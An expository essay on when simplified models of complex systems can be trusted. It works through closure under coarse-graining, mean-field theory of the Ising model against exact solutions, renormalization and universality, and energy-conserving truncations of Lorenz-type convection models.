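# When simplified models of complex systems can be trusted

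## What it means for a simplified model to break a system's laws

A simplified model describes a system of many interacting parts using far fewer quantities than the system has. Forecasters and engineers depend on such models because nobody can measure every part of an atmosphere or an economy, or compute with that many measurements. Some simplified models work very well, but others match the data they were built on and then predict something the system cannot do. We can use a sealed bottle of air to introduce the terms that distinguish the two kinds.

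A one-litre bottle of air at room temperature holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. The full system is all of these molecules, each with its position and velocity. (Where nobody can describe a system completely, the term means the most detailed description available.) An engineer who wants to know whether the bottle will burst uses a reduced model, which consists of the air's volume, temperature and pressure and an equation that connects them. The reduction map is the rule that turns a state of the full system into a state of the reduced model. For temperature, it averages the energy of the molecules' motion and multiplies by a constant; for pressure, it adds up the force of their collisions with the wall and divides by the wall's area. Physicists call such a map coarse-graining when it merges many small parts into a few large ones. An emergent law is a regularity of the whole that is not a property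 of any single part. For example, if the engineer heats the bottle, the pressure rises in proportion to the absolute temperature. This law does not apply to any single molecule because, as *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* (Carroll and Parola, 2024) points out, a word like "temperature" does not apply to an individual particle.

### Laws of the whole

The physicist Philip Anderson gave the best-known argument that large systems have laws of their own. In *More Is Different* (1972), he accepted that all matter obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that a scientist could therefore start from those laws and reconstruct the world.

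Part of Anderson's evidence is a series of molecules of increasing size. In ammonia, a nitrogen atom sits to one side of a triangle of three hydrogen atoms. The laws of quantum mechanics favour neither side, and the nitrogen passes through the triangle and back about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and it inverts at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody had observed it inverting at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule from a living organism, with about 40 atoms, never turns into its mirror image. The same equations govern every case, yet a chemist who extrapolated from ammonia to sugar would be wrong. He added that sharp transitions between states of matter are rigorously defined only in the limit of infinitely many particles, so no study of a small cluster would show one in its pure form. Physicists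 knew all the fundamental laws needed to explain superconductivity (the loss of electrical resistance in some cold materials) 30 years before anyone explained it.

In *The Theory of Everything* (2000), Laughlin and Pines point out that the quantum equation for everyday matter is short and well tested, but nobody can solve it accurately for more than about ten particles, because each added particle multiplies the memory required. Physicists still know, without solving it, that every crystal carries sound, because this follows from the regular arrangement of the atoms, whichever atoms they are. Laughlin and Pines attribute such regularities to "higher organizing principles" and stress how insensitive these are to microscopic detail. This insensitivity is good news for anyone who builds reduced models, since a short description can succeed only where most of the detail makes no difference. Laughlin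 and Pines also warn that approximate calculations for large systems rely on experiment, so they tend to be least reliable where experiments are few and the behaviour has no precedent.

Researchers disagree about whether the higher laws can be deduced from the lower ones, even in principle. Laughlin and Pines hold that some exact effects cannot be. Carroll and Parola find that position hard to understand. They argue that if the theory of the particles is right, it already determines what the particles in a large body will do, so a higher law that did not follow from it would show that the theory was wrong or incomplete. On either view, a reduced model can still break a higher law, because even a law that follows strictly from the behaviour of the parts can disappear when the model summarises them badly.

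### Closure

The condition that separates a good summary from a bad one is closure: the reduced variables now are enough to determine the reduced variables later. Let x be a state of the full system and f the rule that carries it one step forward in time. Let M be the reduction map and F the reduced model's own rule for moving forward. The reduced model is closed if

M(f(x)) = F(M(x)) for every state x.

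A modeller can run the full system for one step and then summarise the result, or summarise first and then run the reduced model for the same step. The two results must match, and if they don't, the reduced model breaks the system's laws. Carroll and Parola base their whole classification of emergence on this agreement.

The formula can be restated without F. Whenever two states x and y of the full system look the same after reduction, so that M(x) = M(y), they must still look the same one step later, so that M(f(x)) = M(f(y)). If this holds for every such pair, F exists and takes each M(x) to M(f(x)). If it fails for even one pair, no F exists, and collecting more data or trying a different equation will not change that. *The arrow of time and the nature of spacetime* (2013) states the same condition in words: a coherent higher-level law arises only if all the lower-level states behind one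 higher-level state lead to the same higher-level result. A modeller can use this form of the condition to test a choice of variables before writing any equation for them.

Carroll and Parola relax the requirement of exact closure everywhere in two ways. The equality may hold only approximately, and it may hold only in a limited domain. The equations of fluid flow, for instance, apply to a gas only when it has enough molecules. But M must stay fixed over time, because a modeller who could adjust the map at every step could make any F fit. They also note that closure is unusual, since discarding information about a system usually ruins prediction.

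A closed model isn't necessarily useful. Liu and Zhang (2026) point out in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* that a map which merges every state of the full system into a single state trivially passes a test of consistency. The resulting model always correctly predicts that the system will be in its only state, but this gives no information about what the full system will do.

### Two patches and their mean

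A system of two variables is enough to show closure failing. In this example, two patches of land are the same size, and no animals move between them. Each patch has a fullness x, from 0 (empty) to 1 (no room left), which grows by x(1 − x) in a season. The gain is zero in an empty patch, which has no animals to breed, and in a full patch, which has no space for more. The reduced model keeps only the mean of x across the two patches.

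If one patch starts at 0 and the other at 1, neither changes, so their mean stays at 0.5. The reduced model applies the growth equation to the mean itself. This gives a gain of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which raises the mean to 0.75 after one season. It rises to about 0.94 the next season and ends at 1. A mean of 1 requires both patches to be full, so the reduced model predicts that animals will fill the empty patch even though it had no parents to produce them.

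No equation that uses only the mean can fix this, because two states with the same mean can have different means one season later. If both patches start at 0.5, the mean is again 0.5, but this time growth is 0.25 and the next mean is 0.75, as the equation predicts.

A line of algebra shows what the mean leaves out. If m is the mean and v the variance (here the square of half the difference between the patches), the true average growth is

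m(1 − m) − v.

With the patches at 0 and 1, v is 0.25 and cancels the growth exactly. With both at 0.5, v is zero. A modeller can therefore restore the law by keeping v as well as m. With two patches this saves nothing, because the model still needs two numbers. With a thousand patches the saving would be large, but there the change in v depends on how lopsided the distribution is, the change in lopsidedness depends on a further quantity, and so on. At some point the modeller has to end this sequence with an assumption.

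If every patch grew by 10 per cent whatever its state, the mean would also grow by 10 per cent, and the reduced model would be closed. Averaging causes an error here because growth is a nonlinear function of x and the patches differ. When they differ little, v is small and so is the error. If the emptier patch held even a handful of animals, both patches would eventually fill and the mean would reach 1, as the reduced model predicts, but later. When a patch is truly empty, the model gets both the final mean and the timing wrong.

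### Closure when chance plays a part

In many systems even the full state gives only the odds of what comes next. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, make a similar idea precise for such systems. They write X for the full system, Z for its reduced description, and I for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Z is informationally closed if

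I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z).

When a reduction is closed, tracking every part of the system gives no better forecast of the summary than the summary's own history does. The paper's smallest example has three states, a, b and c, and a reduction that merges a and b. This reduction is closed exactly when the chance of moving to c is the same from a as from b. This is the earlier test of pairs, with probabilities in place of certainties.

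The Ehrenfest model of a gas is informationally closed. In this model, n molecules occupy two connected chambers. At each step, one molecule is picked at random and changes chamber with probability q. If z molecules are in the first chamber, the count falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. Since q and n are constants, these probabilities depend only on z, and knowing which molecules are in which chamber would not improve the forecast. Rosas and colleagues prove that informational closure is equivalent to causal closure, which concerns interventions, which means deliberately changing a value of the system and observing what follows. In the gas, setting the count gives as much control over later counts as choosing the chamber of every molecule. This equivalence is guaranteed only if X, the detailed description of the system, leaves out nothing that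 matters.

*Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (Rosas, 2025) explains why the count of molecules works where the mean of the patches failed. If exchanging parts of a system leaves its dynamics unchanged, a modeller may merge all states that differ only by such an exchange, and the result is closed. The molecules are interchangeable and each is in one of two places, so if the modeller ignores which molecule is which, only the count remains. The two patches are also interchangeable, so the modeller may ignore which one is full. But no exchange of patches turns "one full, one empty" into "both half full", so the symmetry does not justify merging those two states, as the mean does. Rosas also tested the principle on a network of 400 artificial neurons that stored three letters in every rotation and reflection. When states were grouped by symmetry, the network's current group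 predicted its group 250 steps later substantially better than with random groupings of the same size.

Another example from the 2024 paper, given in an appendix, shows that a reduced model can fit the data without being closed. A system has four states. From state 1 or 3 it moves to 1 or 2, and from state 2 or 4 it moves to 3 or 4, with equal chances in each case. The reduction merges 1 and 2 into A, and 3 and 4 into B. If the system starts at random, the record of As and Bs has exactly the statistics of a fair coin. A modeller who has only this record will conclude that the next letter is pure chance, and no amount of further data from the record will count against that conclusion. But the full state determines the next letter. If someone intervenes to put the system into state 2, the next letter must be B, while the coin model still gives B a probability of one half.

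Some researchers doubt that closure deserves as much weight as Rosas and colleagues give it. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) objects that checking for consistency does not measure what the higher level contributes causally, and describes a higher level that is fully consistent with the one below it but contributes nothing. In Quanta Magazine's *The New Math of How Large-Scale Order Emerges*, the complex-systems researcher Chris Adami resists the idea that a higher level drives anything, since its variables are "just degrees of freedom that you've invented". Both objections concern whether a closed level is a cause in its own right. Closure can still be used to tell whether a forecast from the summary can match one from the parts.

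The practical difficulty is more serious. Rosas and colleagues concede that their theory is hard to apply to data from large systems. They add that even a complete description of a system's parts, as with a deep neural network, may not reveal which summaries are closed.

### Lost laws and unacceptable conclusions

A reduced model can break one of the full system's laws in two ways. The map M may drop something the future depends on, as the mean of the patches does, and the modeller then needs more variables. Or M may be adequate but the equation F wrong, in which case a better equation in the same variables is enough. Conserved quantities illustrate the second case. Rosas and colleagues show that any quantity the full system conserves is automatically closed, because its future value equals its present value. So if a reduced model tracks the total energy of an isolated system and that total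 drifts, the error is in F.

Simplification can destroy four kinds of law. The first is a conserved quantity. The second is a threshold, where behaviour changes abruptly, as when steam at atmospheric pressure turns to water at 100 °C. A reduced model may put the threshold in the wrong place, miss it, or produce one that the system does not have. The third is a rule of aggregate behaviour, which describes how a total responds when its parts differ. For example, one full patch and one empty patch do not grow, but averaging them hides this. The fourth is the system's response to new conditions. The gas law describes steam well at 150 °C, but it predicts that cooling the steam to 50 °C at constant pressure would shrink its volume by about a quarter, when in fact the steam condenses to less than a thousandth of its volume. Measurements taken above the boiling point would not have revealed the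 error.

Every reduced model is wrong about something, so error alone is not a reason to reject one. A conclusion from a reduced model is unacceptable if the full system cannot behave that way, or if acting on the conclusion would do harm. For example, the forecast that a full patch and an empty patch will end with a mean of 1 is unacceptable because no sequence of seasons in the full system leads to that result.

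The second ground matters once somebody uses the forecast. Suppose a manager sees a mean of 0.5, calculates growth of 0.25 per patch, and lets hunters take that growth each season, 0.5 in total. In the reduced model the mean returns to 0.5 every year and the harvest can continue indefinitely. In the full system all the animals live in one patch. The first harvest cuts the population from 1 to 0.5. It grows to 0.75, and the second harvest cuts it to 0.25. It then grows to about 0.44, which is less than the quota, so the third harvest removes every animal. If the patches had started at 0.01 and 0.99, the forecast that both would fill if left alone would have been true, but the same quota would still have emptied them, one season later.

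## Magnets: an averaged model predicts a transition that does not exist

In the two-patch example, the mean gave a false forecast because it left out the difference between the patches. Physicists used the same kind of average to explain why iron is magnetic when cool but abruptly loses its magnetism above a certain temperature. Their averaged theory is a good test case because mathematicians have since solved some simple models of magnets exactly, so we can compare its predictions with the exact answers.

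The averaged model came before the detailed one, as de Oliveira recounts in *Origins of the Ising model* (2025). In 1907 Pierre Weiss proposed that each elementary magnet in a material responds to a "molecular field" produced by the others, and that this field is proportional to the magnetisation of the whole material. He compared the resulting curve with his own measurements on magnetite from −79 °C to 587 °C, the temperature at which magnetite loses its magnetism. In 1920 Wilhelm Lenz described a crystal whose elementary magnets each take one of two positions and act only on their neighbours. He gave the problem to his student Ernst Ising.

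### The Ising model and its average

An Ising model has a spin at every site of a lattice, and each spin is either +1 (up) or −1 (down). A pair of neighbours contributes −J to the energy if the two spins agree and +J if they differ, where J is a positive constant. At temperature T, a state of the lattice with energy E occurs with a probability proportional to exp(−E/kT), where Boltzmann's constant k converts temperature into energy. At low temperatures, the lattice is usually in one of the few states in which neighbours agree. At high temperatures, energy matters less, and the lattice is usually disordered because far more states are disordered.

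The magnetisation m is the mean of all the spins. The lattice is a magnet if m stays nonzero when no outside field acts on it. Anderson's point that such a switch is perfectly sharp only in an infinite system applies here too, but with 10²³ atoms the difference is undetectable.

A lattice of N spins has 2ᴺ states, and the reduced model replaces them with the single number m. To derive its equation, take one spin s with z neighbours. Its energy is −Js times the sum of the neighbouring spins. The mean-field approximation replaces each neighbour with m, so the sum becomes zm and the energy becomes −zJms. The odds of up against down are then exp(zJm/kT) to exp(−zJm/kT), which gives the spin an average value of tanh(zJm/kT). Since this spin is no different from the rest, its average must itself equal m:

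m = tanh(zJm/kT).

Zero always solves this equation. To find other solutions, plot both sides against m. The left side is a straight line of slope 1. The right side leaves the origin with slope zJ/kT and then flattens. If zJ/kT is less than 1, the curve stays below the line and zero is the only solution. If it is greater than 1, the curve starts above the line and crosses it at some positive m, with a mirror image at −m. The reduced model therefore puts the magnetic transition at kT = zJ. Just below that temperature, which physicists write as Tc, the approximation tanh x ≈ x − x³/3 gives

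m² ≈ 3(Tc − T)/Tc,

so the magnetisation grows as the distance from the transition raised to the power 1/2. Physicists call this power a critical exponent.

*From Spins to Fields*, a set of University of Cambridge lecture notes, reaches the same equation by assuming that a state's energy depends only on m, and adds that "guess" would be a better name for this than "approximation". The assumption fails badly in a chain. Suppose 1,000 spins are in a row, the first 500 up and the rest down. Only one of the 999 neighbouring pairs has opposite spins, so the energy is −997J. If up and down alternate instead, every pair has opposite spins and the energy is +999J. Both states have m = 0, so the reduced model gives both an energy of zero.

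The symmetry principle that Rosas applied to interchangeable molecules explains when using the average would be accurate. If every spin interacted equally with every other, exchanging two spins would never change the energy. The energy would then depend only on m, and the mean-field equation would be exact for a very large system. On a lattice, exchanging two spins usually changes which neighbours agree, so it can change the energy.

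### The predictions and the true values

| Lattice | Neighbours z | Mean-field transition, kT | True transition, kT | True exponent of m (mean field: 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 2 | 2J | none above zero | no transition |
| Square | 4 | 4J | about 2.269J | 1/8 |
| Cubic | 6 | 6J | about 4.51J | about 0.326 |

The values for the square lattice are exact. Kramers and Wannier located the transition in 1941, and Yang derived the exponent in 1952. Nobody has solved the cubic lattice exactly. *Pushing the Limits of Monte Carlo Simulations for the 3d Ising Model* (Ferrenberg, Xu and Landau, 2018) located its transition by simulating cubes of up to 1,024 spins on a side, which took about 20 million processor-hours. The best estimate of the exponent comes from *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (Chang, Dommes and colleagues, 2024), which narrowed the possible values by requiring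 a theory of the critical point to be consistent with its own symmetries.

The mean-field transition temperature is about 33 per cent too high for the cubic lattice and 76 per cent too high for the square lattice. At kT = 3J, the equation predicts that about 89 per cent of the spins on a square lattice point the same way, but in fact the spins are split evenly between the two directions. The exponent is also wrong, and rescaling the temperature to put the transition in the right place would not correct it. When the distance below the transition halves, the equation predicts that m will fall by 29 per cent, but it falls by 20 per cent on the cubic lattice and 8 per cent on the square lattice.

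Both errors come from ignoring correlations, the tendency of nearby spins to agree beyond what their average implies. The University of Edinburgh's *Mean-Field Theory of the Ising Model* shows that this also makes the theory inconsistent. An exact identity relates the sum of the correlations between all pairs of spins to the magnet's response to a weak field. The mean-field equation predicts that this response grows without limit near the transition. But the approximation treats different spins as independent, so the correlations between them are zero, and the identity then gives a finite response.

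### Why a chain cannot order

The reduced model predicts a transition that the chain does not have. At kT = J, it predicts that 98 per cent of the spins point one way, but the true magnetisation is zero.

The reason lies in the free energy, which is the energy minus the temperature times the entropy. A system at a fixed temperature settles where its free energy is lowest. Start with a chain of N spins, all up, and turn over every spin to the right of some point. Only the pair at the break now disagrees, so the energy rises by 2J. The break could be in any of about N places, which adds an entropy of k ln N. The free energy therefore changes by

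2J − kT ln N.

At any temperature above zero, this is negative once N exceeds exp(2J/kT). Breaks then appear, the same argument applies to each long piece between them, and the up and down stretches cancel. This takes a chain of only eight spins at kT = J, but about 485 million at a tenth of that temperature. At the lower temperature, a chain of a thousand spins would be perfectly ordered at almost any moment, and someone who measured only such chains would have no reason to doubt the mean-field prediction.

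On a square lattice, a boundary between up and down regions is a line, and a line of n links has energy 2Jn. At each link it can continue in about three directions, so it has about 3ⁿ possible shapes and an entropy of kn ln 3. Its free energy is n(2J − kT ln 3), which is positive when kT is below about 1.82J, so long boundaries do not form and order survives. The University of Edinburgh's *Exact Results for the Ising Model* gives both arguments and calls mean-field theory "disastrously wrong in one dimension". It also notes that a sharper version of the argument for the square lattice proves that 1.82J is a lower bound on the true transition.

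Ising solved the chain correctly but wrongly argued that a three-dimensional lattice would not order either. Karl Herzfeld replied in the same year, 1925, that this would need proof. In 1932 John van Vleck, who had obtained order from Weiss's average, blamed the conflict with Ising's result on the way Ising had multiplied the spins together, but the real cause was the number of dimensions. Rudolf Peierls gave the boundary argument for the square in 1936. According to de Oliveira, Peierls's proof had a defect, which Robert Griffiths repaired in 1964.

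A richer average can restore the missing law. In 1935 Hans Bethe, working on the arrangement of atoms in alloys, kept the probabilities of neighbouring pairs as well as those of single sites. In the language of magnets, his method puts the transition at

kT = 2J / ln(z/(z − 2)).

For the chain, z is 2, so the logarithm is infinite and the transition temperature is correctly zero. The formula also removes much of the error for the square and the cube, giving 2.89J and 4.93J. As with the patches, where the modeller had to keep the variance, adding one variable corrects the worst error. But the exponent does not improve. When Peierls applied an equivalent method to atoms on a surface, the square of the order was still proportional to the distance from the transition, which again gives an exponent of 1/2.

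### Removing spins and keeping the law

Another way to simplify the chain is to remove every second spin and work out what coupling the remaining spins need so that their statistics stay the same. Write K for J/kT, the strength of the coupling relative to the temperature. Consider a spin between two others. Adding up the probabilities of its two values gives 2 cosh 2K if the outer spins agree and 2 if they differ. The outer spins therefore behave as if they were direct neighbours with a new coupling K′, where exp(2K′) = cosh 2K. This rearranges to

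tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

The formula gives new neighbours the correlation they had when they were two places apart, since the correlation between spins r places apart in a chain is tanh K raised to the power r. *Introduction to renormalization* notes that, in general, the remaining spins keep exactly the correlations they had. *Thermodynamics and Feature Extraction by Machine Learning* (2018) adds that the step creates no new kinds of interaction. The reduced model is another Ising chain with half the spins, and its predictions for those spins are exact. The mean-field approximation also eliminates a spin's neighbours, but it gives them a fixed average value, whereas here both of their possible values contribute.

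If the chain starts at K = 1, where kT = J, the first step lowers K to 0.663, and three more lower it to 0.350, 0.114 and 0.013. One spin in 16 remains, and these spins behave like neighbours in a chain about 78 times as hot, with almost no tendency to align. A colder chain needs more steps. At K = 3, each early step lowers K by only about 0.35, but K still falls to zero. *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains* (2024) shows that a step leaves K unchanged only at K = 0 and K = ∞, and the second means a temperature of exactly zero. The repeated simplification therefore proves that the chain has no transition at any positive temperature.

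Physicists call this method of repeated coarse-graining the renormalization group. Leo Kadanoff, Kenneth Wilson and Michael Fisher were among those who developed it from the mid-1960s. The method is seldom exact for systems other than the chain. A spin on the square lattice has four neighbours, and removing it couples them to one another and adds a term that involves all four together. The next step produces still more terms. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) describes this proliferation as typical of the method. In practice, physicists therefore have to decide which terms to drop. *Renormalization for Philosophers* (2014) describes the general picture, in which the full list of couplings is a point in a space with one dimension for each kind of interaction. The point moves as the scale of the description changes.

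On the square lattice, if K starts below about 0.441, the couplings weaken with each step and the lattice is disordered at large scales. If K starts above that value, they strengthen and the lattice orders. Exactly at the transition, the couplings approach a fixed point, which is a set of couplings that the step leaves unchanged.

The critical exponents follow from how quickly the couplings leave this fixed point. Suppose a step doubles the spacing and multiplies a small distance from the transition by λ. The correlation length, roughly the size of the largest cluster of agreeing spins, stays the same physically but spans half as many spacings. It must therefore vary as the distance from the transition to the power −ν, with ν = ln 2/ln λ. For the cubic lattice ν is about 0.63, so each doubling of scale roughly triples the distance from the transition.

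### Universality

Many different lists of couplings approach the same fixed point. Most details of a material are irrelevant in the technical sense that they shrink with every step. They affect the transition temperature but not the exponents. Physicists call this universality. *Critical Ising Model on the Periodic Cubic Lattice $(\mathbb{Z}/L\mathbb{Z})^3$* (Yuan, 2026) gives the example of three cubic lattices, one plain, one with an extra site at the centre of each cube, and one with extra sites on the faces. They have different transition temperatures but the same exponents.

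The same exponents describe water at its critical point, the temperature and pressure at which liquid and vapour become indistinguishable. This is less surprising if we divide space into cells and call a cell "up" if it holds a molecule and "down" if it is empty. If neighbouring molecules attract, the energy has the same form as in the Ising model, and the difference in density between liquid and vapour corresponds to the magnetisation. Real water is far more complicated than this lattice, but the renormalization argument implies that the complications do not affect the exponents. Universality may also extend beyond thermal equilibrium. In 1991 de Oliveira studied a model with two-valued sites and short-range interactions that never settles into equilibrium, and found the Ising exponents there too.

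The number of dimensions does matter, and above four of them the mean-field exponents become correct. To see why, let t be the distance from the transition as a fraction of Tc, and compare the random fluctuations of the magnetisation with the magnetisation itself. Take a block as wide as the correlation length ξ, which in d dimensions contains about ξᵈ spins. The mean square fluctuation of the block's average is proportional to χ/ξᵈ, where χ is the response to a weak field. In mean-field theory χ grows as 1/t, ξ grows as t to the power −1/2, and m² shrinks in proportion to t. The fluctuations divided by m² therefore vary as

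t^((d − 4)/2).

In three dimensions this ratio is t to the power −1/2, so moving a hundred times closer to the transition makes the fluctuations ten times larger relative to m². The average therefore becomes useless near the transition, where the theory needs it. In five dimensions the fluctuations become ten times smaller relative to m² over the same range, and the average correctly describes how the magnet behaves as it approaches the transition, although it still puts the transition at too high a temperature.

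Mathematicians have confirmed much of this picture. Yuan reports that Michael Aizenman proved for five or more dimensions, and Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin proved for four, that the large-scale fluctuations at the transition follow the same bell-curve statistics as those of a system without interactions. For fewer than four dimensions, Wilson and Fisher treated the dimension d as continuous and calculated corrections to the mean-field exponents in powers of 4 − d. In *Benchmarking the Ising Universality Class in 3 ≤ d < 4 dimensions*, Bonanno, Cappelli and colleagues (2022) computed the exponents across this range by another method and found very good agreement with the expansion.

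### Whether universality counts against reduction

Most details of a material's parts do not affect the exponents, which might surprise someone who wants to explain matter from its parts. Goldenfeld (2023), in *There's Plenty of Room in the Middle*, takes up an argument that Fisher made in 1988. Fisher wrote that deriving the Ising model from atomic theory "really would not be a 'great success'". The model describes ferromagnets, fluids and alloys, so it is unclear which of them the derivation would be for.

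Goldenfeld argues that making such a minimal model more realistic would complicate the calculation without changing the exponents, so he denies that the model is a poor approximation. He accepts that detail matters for other quantities. The first successful theory of superconductivity used a crude interaction between electrons, and physicists later had to add properties of particular metals to calculate their transition temperatures accurately. When Goldenfeld and his students applied these ideas to how smooth flow in a pipe becomes turbulent, they looked for the universality class and did not try to calculate the critical flow rate, because the theory gives no reason to expect a minimal model to predict that rate correctly. Others have since tried the ideas on neural networks.

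Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of explanation is reductive. Robert Batterman holds that it is not, because it works by showing that many different microscopic systems lead to one fixed point, which requires eliminating their details. Alexander Franklin replies that microscopic structure still determines which systems belong to a universality class, and that universality alone is not an argument against reduction.

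In *Universality as Presupposed and Recovered Simplicity*, accepted for the 2026 meeting of the Philosophy of Science Association, Morita agrees with Franklin that universality alone does not establish emergence. The ideal gas law is universal, since many different gases obey it, but its derivation presupposes simplicity by starting from molecules with no volume and no attraction. At a critical point, the renormalization group recovers simplicity by starting from varied systems and identifying which of their differences matter. Morita counts only the second case as emergence. Critical behaviour derived from the van der Waals equation for fluids would not qualify, because that equation simplifies the molecules in advance.

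The evidence supports Franklin's view that the exponents follow from the parts. The simulation by Ferrenberg and colleagues contained only spins and their couplings, and it gave ν = 0.62991, with an uncertainty of 0.00009. Chang and colleagues obtained 0.62997 with a method that uses no lattice. But a simulation of a cubic lattice does not explain why water has the same exponent, and Batterman is right that the explanation depends on discarding detail. Morita defines emergence by what it takes to make a regularity intelligible, so a law can be emergent in this sense and still follow from the parts. For example, a physicist derives the formula for the chain from the spins by eliminating half of them.

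## Heated fluids: dropping terms breaks the conservation of energy

Fluid dynamicists have to choose which terms to drop when they reduce the equations of a moving fluid to a few variables. Physicists make a similar choice when they remove some of the spins from a square lattice, because each step creates new couplings and they can't keep them all. In a fluid model, a poor choice can make energy appear from nothing.

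The standard case is a layer of fluid with a warm floor and a cool ceiling. Forms of it occur in the atmosphere, the oceans, the Earth's mantle and the interiors of stars. If the temperature difference is small, the fluid stays still and conducts heat upward, and the temperature falls linearly with height. Above a critical difference, warm fluid rises and cool fluid sinks, forming rolls. Lord Rayleigh calculated this threshold in 1916. The Rayleigh number measures the strength of the heating relative to the viscosity and conduction that oppose the motion. Below, r is the Rayleigh number divided by its critical value, so convection begins at r = 1.

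### Modes and truncation

The full system is a pair of equations for flow in a vertical slice of the layer. One governs the motion, and the other governs how far the temperature departs from the straight-line profile of pure conduction. To reduce them, a modeller first writes each field as a sum of wave patterns, or modes. Mode (m, n) has m waves across a chosen width and n half-waves from floor to ceiling. If the height h runs from 0 to π, the fluid in mode (1, 1), a roll, rises and sinks in proportion to cos(kx) sin h, where x is the horizontal position and k sets the width of the roll. Modes with m = 0 vary only with height. The amplitudes of all the infinitely many modes together describe the fluid completely. Truncation keeps a few modes and sets the amplitudes of the rest to zero.

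The modes influence one another because the moving fluid carries heat. Suppose the temperature has a component sin 2h, which is mode (0, 2). Its slope is 2 cos 2h, and roll (1, 1) moves fluid up and down this slope, which changes the temperature in proportion to

2 sin h cos 2h = sin 3h − sin h.

The roll therefore produces a pattern with three half-waves as well as one with a single half-wave. A model without mode (1, 3) drops the three-half-wave pattern at every instant.

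### Lorenz's three equations

The best-known truncation keeps three modes. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, wrote X for the strength of roll (1, 1), Y for temperature mode (1, 1), which is the contrast between rising and sinking fluid, and Z for temperature mode (0, 2), which measures how far the average temperature at each height has departed from the straight line. The equations are

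dX/dt = σ(Y − X)

dY/dt = X(r − Z) − Y

dZ/dt = XY − bZ.

Here σ, the Prandtl number, is the ratio of the fluid's viscosity to its thermal conductivity, and b depends on the width of the rolls. The product XY is the heat that the roll carries upward. This heat distorts the temperature profile and raises Z. A larger Z weakens the temperature contrast that drives the roll.

Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took the equations from Barry Saltzman's work. *The Saltzman–Lorenz Exchange in 1961* (Lewis and Lakshmivarahan, 2024) describes how Saltzman developed a model of convection with 52 modes and concentrated on a version with seven. When Lorenz visited him in Hartford, Connecticut, Saltzman showed him a solution that would not settle down. In such cases, Lorenz reports, four of the seven variables died away and the other three kept fluctuating irregularly.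 Keeping only those three from the start gives the same solutions.

Lorenz set σ = 10 and b = 8/3, as Saltzman had. In his equations, convection starts at r = 1, in agreement with Rayleigh, and steady convection becomes unstable at r = 470/19, or about 24.74. At r = 28 he computed a solution that switched at irregular intervals between circling one steady state and circling the other, behaviour that later became known as chaos. Lorenz warned that the equations might be realistic just above r = 1 but not for strong convection, "in view of the extreme truncation".

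The deleted pattern sin 3h gives an idea of how extreme the truncation was. In Lorenz's steady convection, this pattern would feed temperature mode (1, 3) at r − 1 times the net rate at which mode (1, 1), which Lorenz kept, gains heat. Conduction damps mode (1, 3) 19/3 times as fast as mode (1, 1). If we ignore other effects, mode (1, 3) would therefore reach 3(r − 1)/19 times the size of mode (1, 1). That is under 2 per cent at r = 1.1, 63 per cent at r = 5, and over 400 per cent at r = 28.

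### Where the energy goes

Dropping terms can break two laws of the full equations. The first is that, without viscosity and conduction, the sum of the fluid's kinetic and potential energy is constant. The potential energy falls when warm fluid rises. The second is that, with viscosity and conduction included, a layer in a steady state must carry the same amount of heat across every height, because otherwise heat would build up somewhere.

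Whether a truncation obeys these laws depends on how rolls change the average temperature at each height. A roll with n half-waves carries heat upward at a rate that varies with height as

sin² nh = (1 − cos 2nh)/2.

The roll carries more heat at some heights than at others, so some levels lose heat and others gain it. The average temperature at each level then changes in the pattern sin 2nh, which is temperature mode (0, 2n). If the model lacks this mode, rising warm fluid still speeds up the flow, but the average temperature does not respond and the fluid loses no potential energy, so the total energy rises. When the flow carries warm fluid downward, the total energy falls for the same reason. The model also needs this mode in a steady state, so that conduction can carry more heat at the heights where the roll carries less.

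Lorenz's three modes pass this test. They are the motion and temperature of roll (1, 1), and temperature mode (0, 2). Without viscosity and conduction, the first and third equations become dX/dt = σY and dZ/dt = XY, so X²/2 − σZ, which is proportional to the model's energy, stays constant.

However, *Minimal atmospheric finite-mode models preserving symmetry and generalized Hamiltonian structures* (Bihlo and Staufer, 2009) shows that Lorenz's model loses other features of the fluid. The frictionless equations also conserve a quantity that combines the fluid's rotation with its temperature. With Lorenz's modes this quantity is always zero, so its conservation doesn't constrain the model. The symmetries of a horizontally repeating layer also don't justify his choice of modes, because the rolls could sit anywhere along such a layer, but Lorenz fixed their position. Bihlo and Staufer restore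 the missing structure with a six-variable model, whose equations without friction are those of a symmetrical spinning top.

### A model that runs away

Experiments on heated layers had revealed horizontal flows much wider than the layer is deep, although nothing was pushing the fluid sideways. In 1986 Louis Howard and Ruby Krishnamurti extended Lorenz's model to study this shear flow. For motion, they kept the shear mode (0, 1) and the roll modes (1, 1) and (1, 2). For temperature, they kept modes (1, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 2) but left out (0, 4), which the model needs to conserve energy when it includes roll (1, 2).

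Thiffeault and Horton measured the effect of this omission in *Energy-Conserving Truncations for Convection with Shear Flow*. They ran the six-mode model without viscosity or conduction, so its energy should have stayed constant, but it varied by factors of 1.8 and 2.8 in their two runs. When they added mode (0, 4), the energy stayed constant to the precision of the computer.

With viscosity and conduction included, the six-mode model has solutions that grow without limit when the heating is strong enough. Howard and Krishnamurti had noticed this themselves. A simple starting state shows how it can happen. Let A be the strength of roll (1, 2) and B its temperature contrast, and set every other mode to zero. None of the other modes then responds, and the model reduces to

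dA/dt = −σ(k² + 4)A + σRkB/(k² + 4)

dB/dt = −(k² + 4)B + kA,

where R is the Rayleigh number, scaled for a layer of depth π. The motion strengthens the contrast and the contrast strengthens the motion. If R exceeds (k² + 4)³/k², this feedback outpaces friction and conduction, and both variables grow exponentially for ever. Thiffeault and Horton used k = 1.2, which puts the threshold at r = 11.1. In their calculations, the heat flux of the six-mode model starts to climb rapidly at about r = 11.

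Mode (0, 4) stops the growth. As roll (1, 2) carries heat upward, it changes the average temperature profile, which reduces the term kA that makes the contrast grow. The three variables then obey a rescaled version of Lorenz's equations, whose solutions stay bounded.

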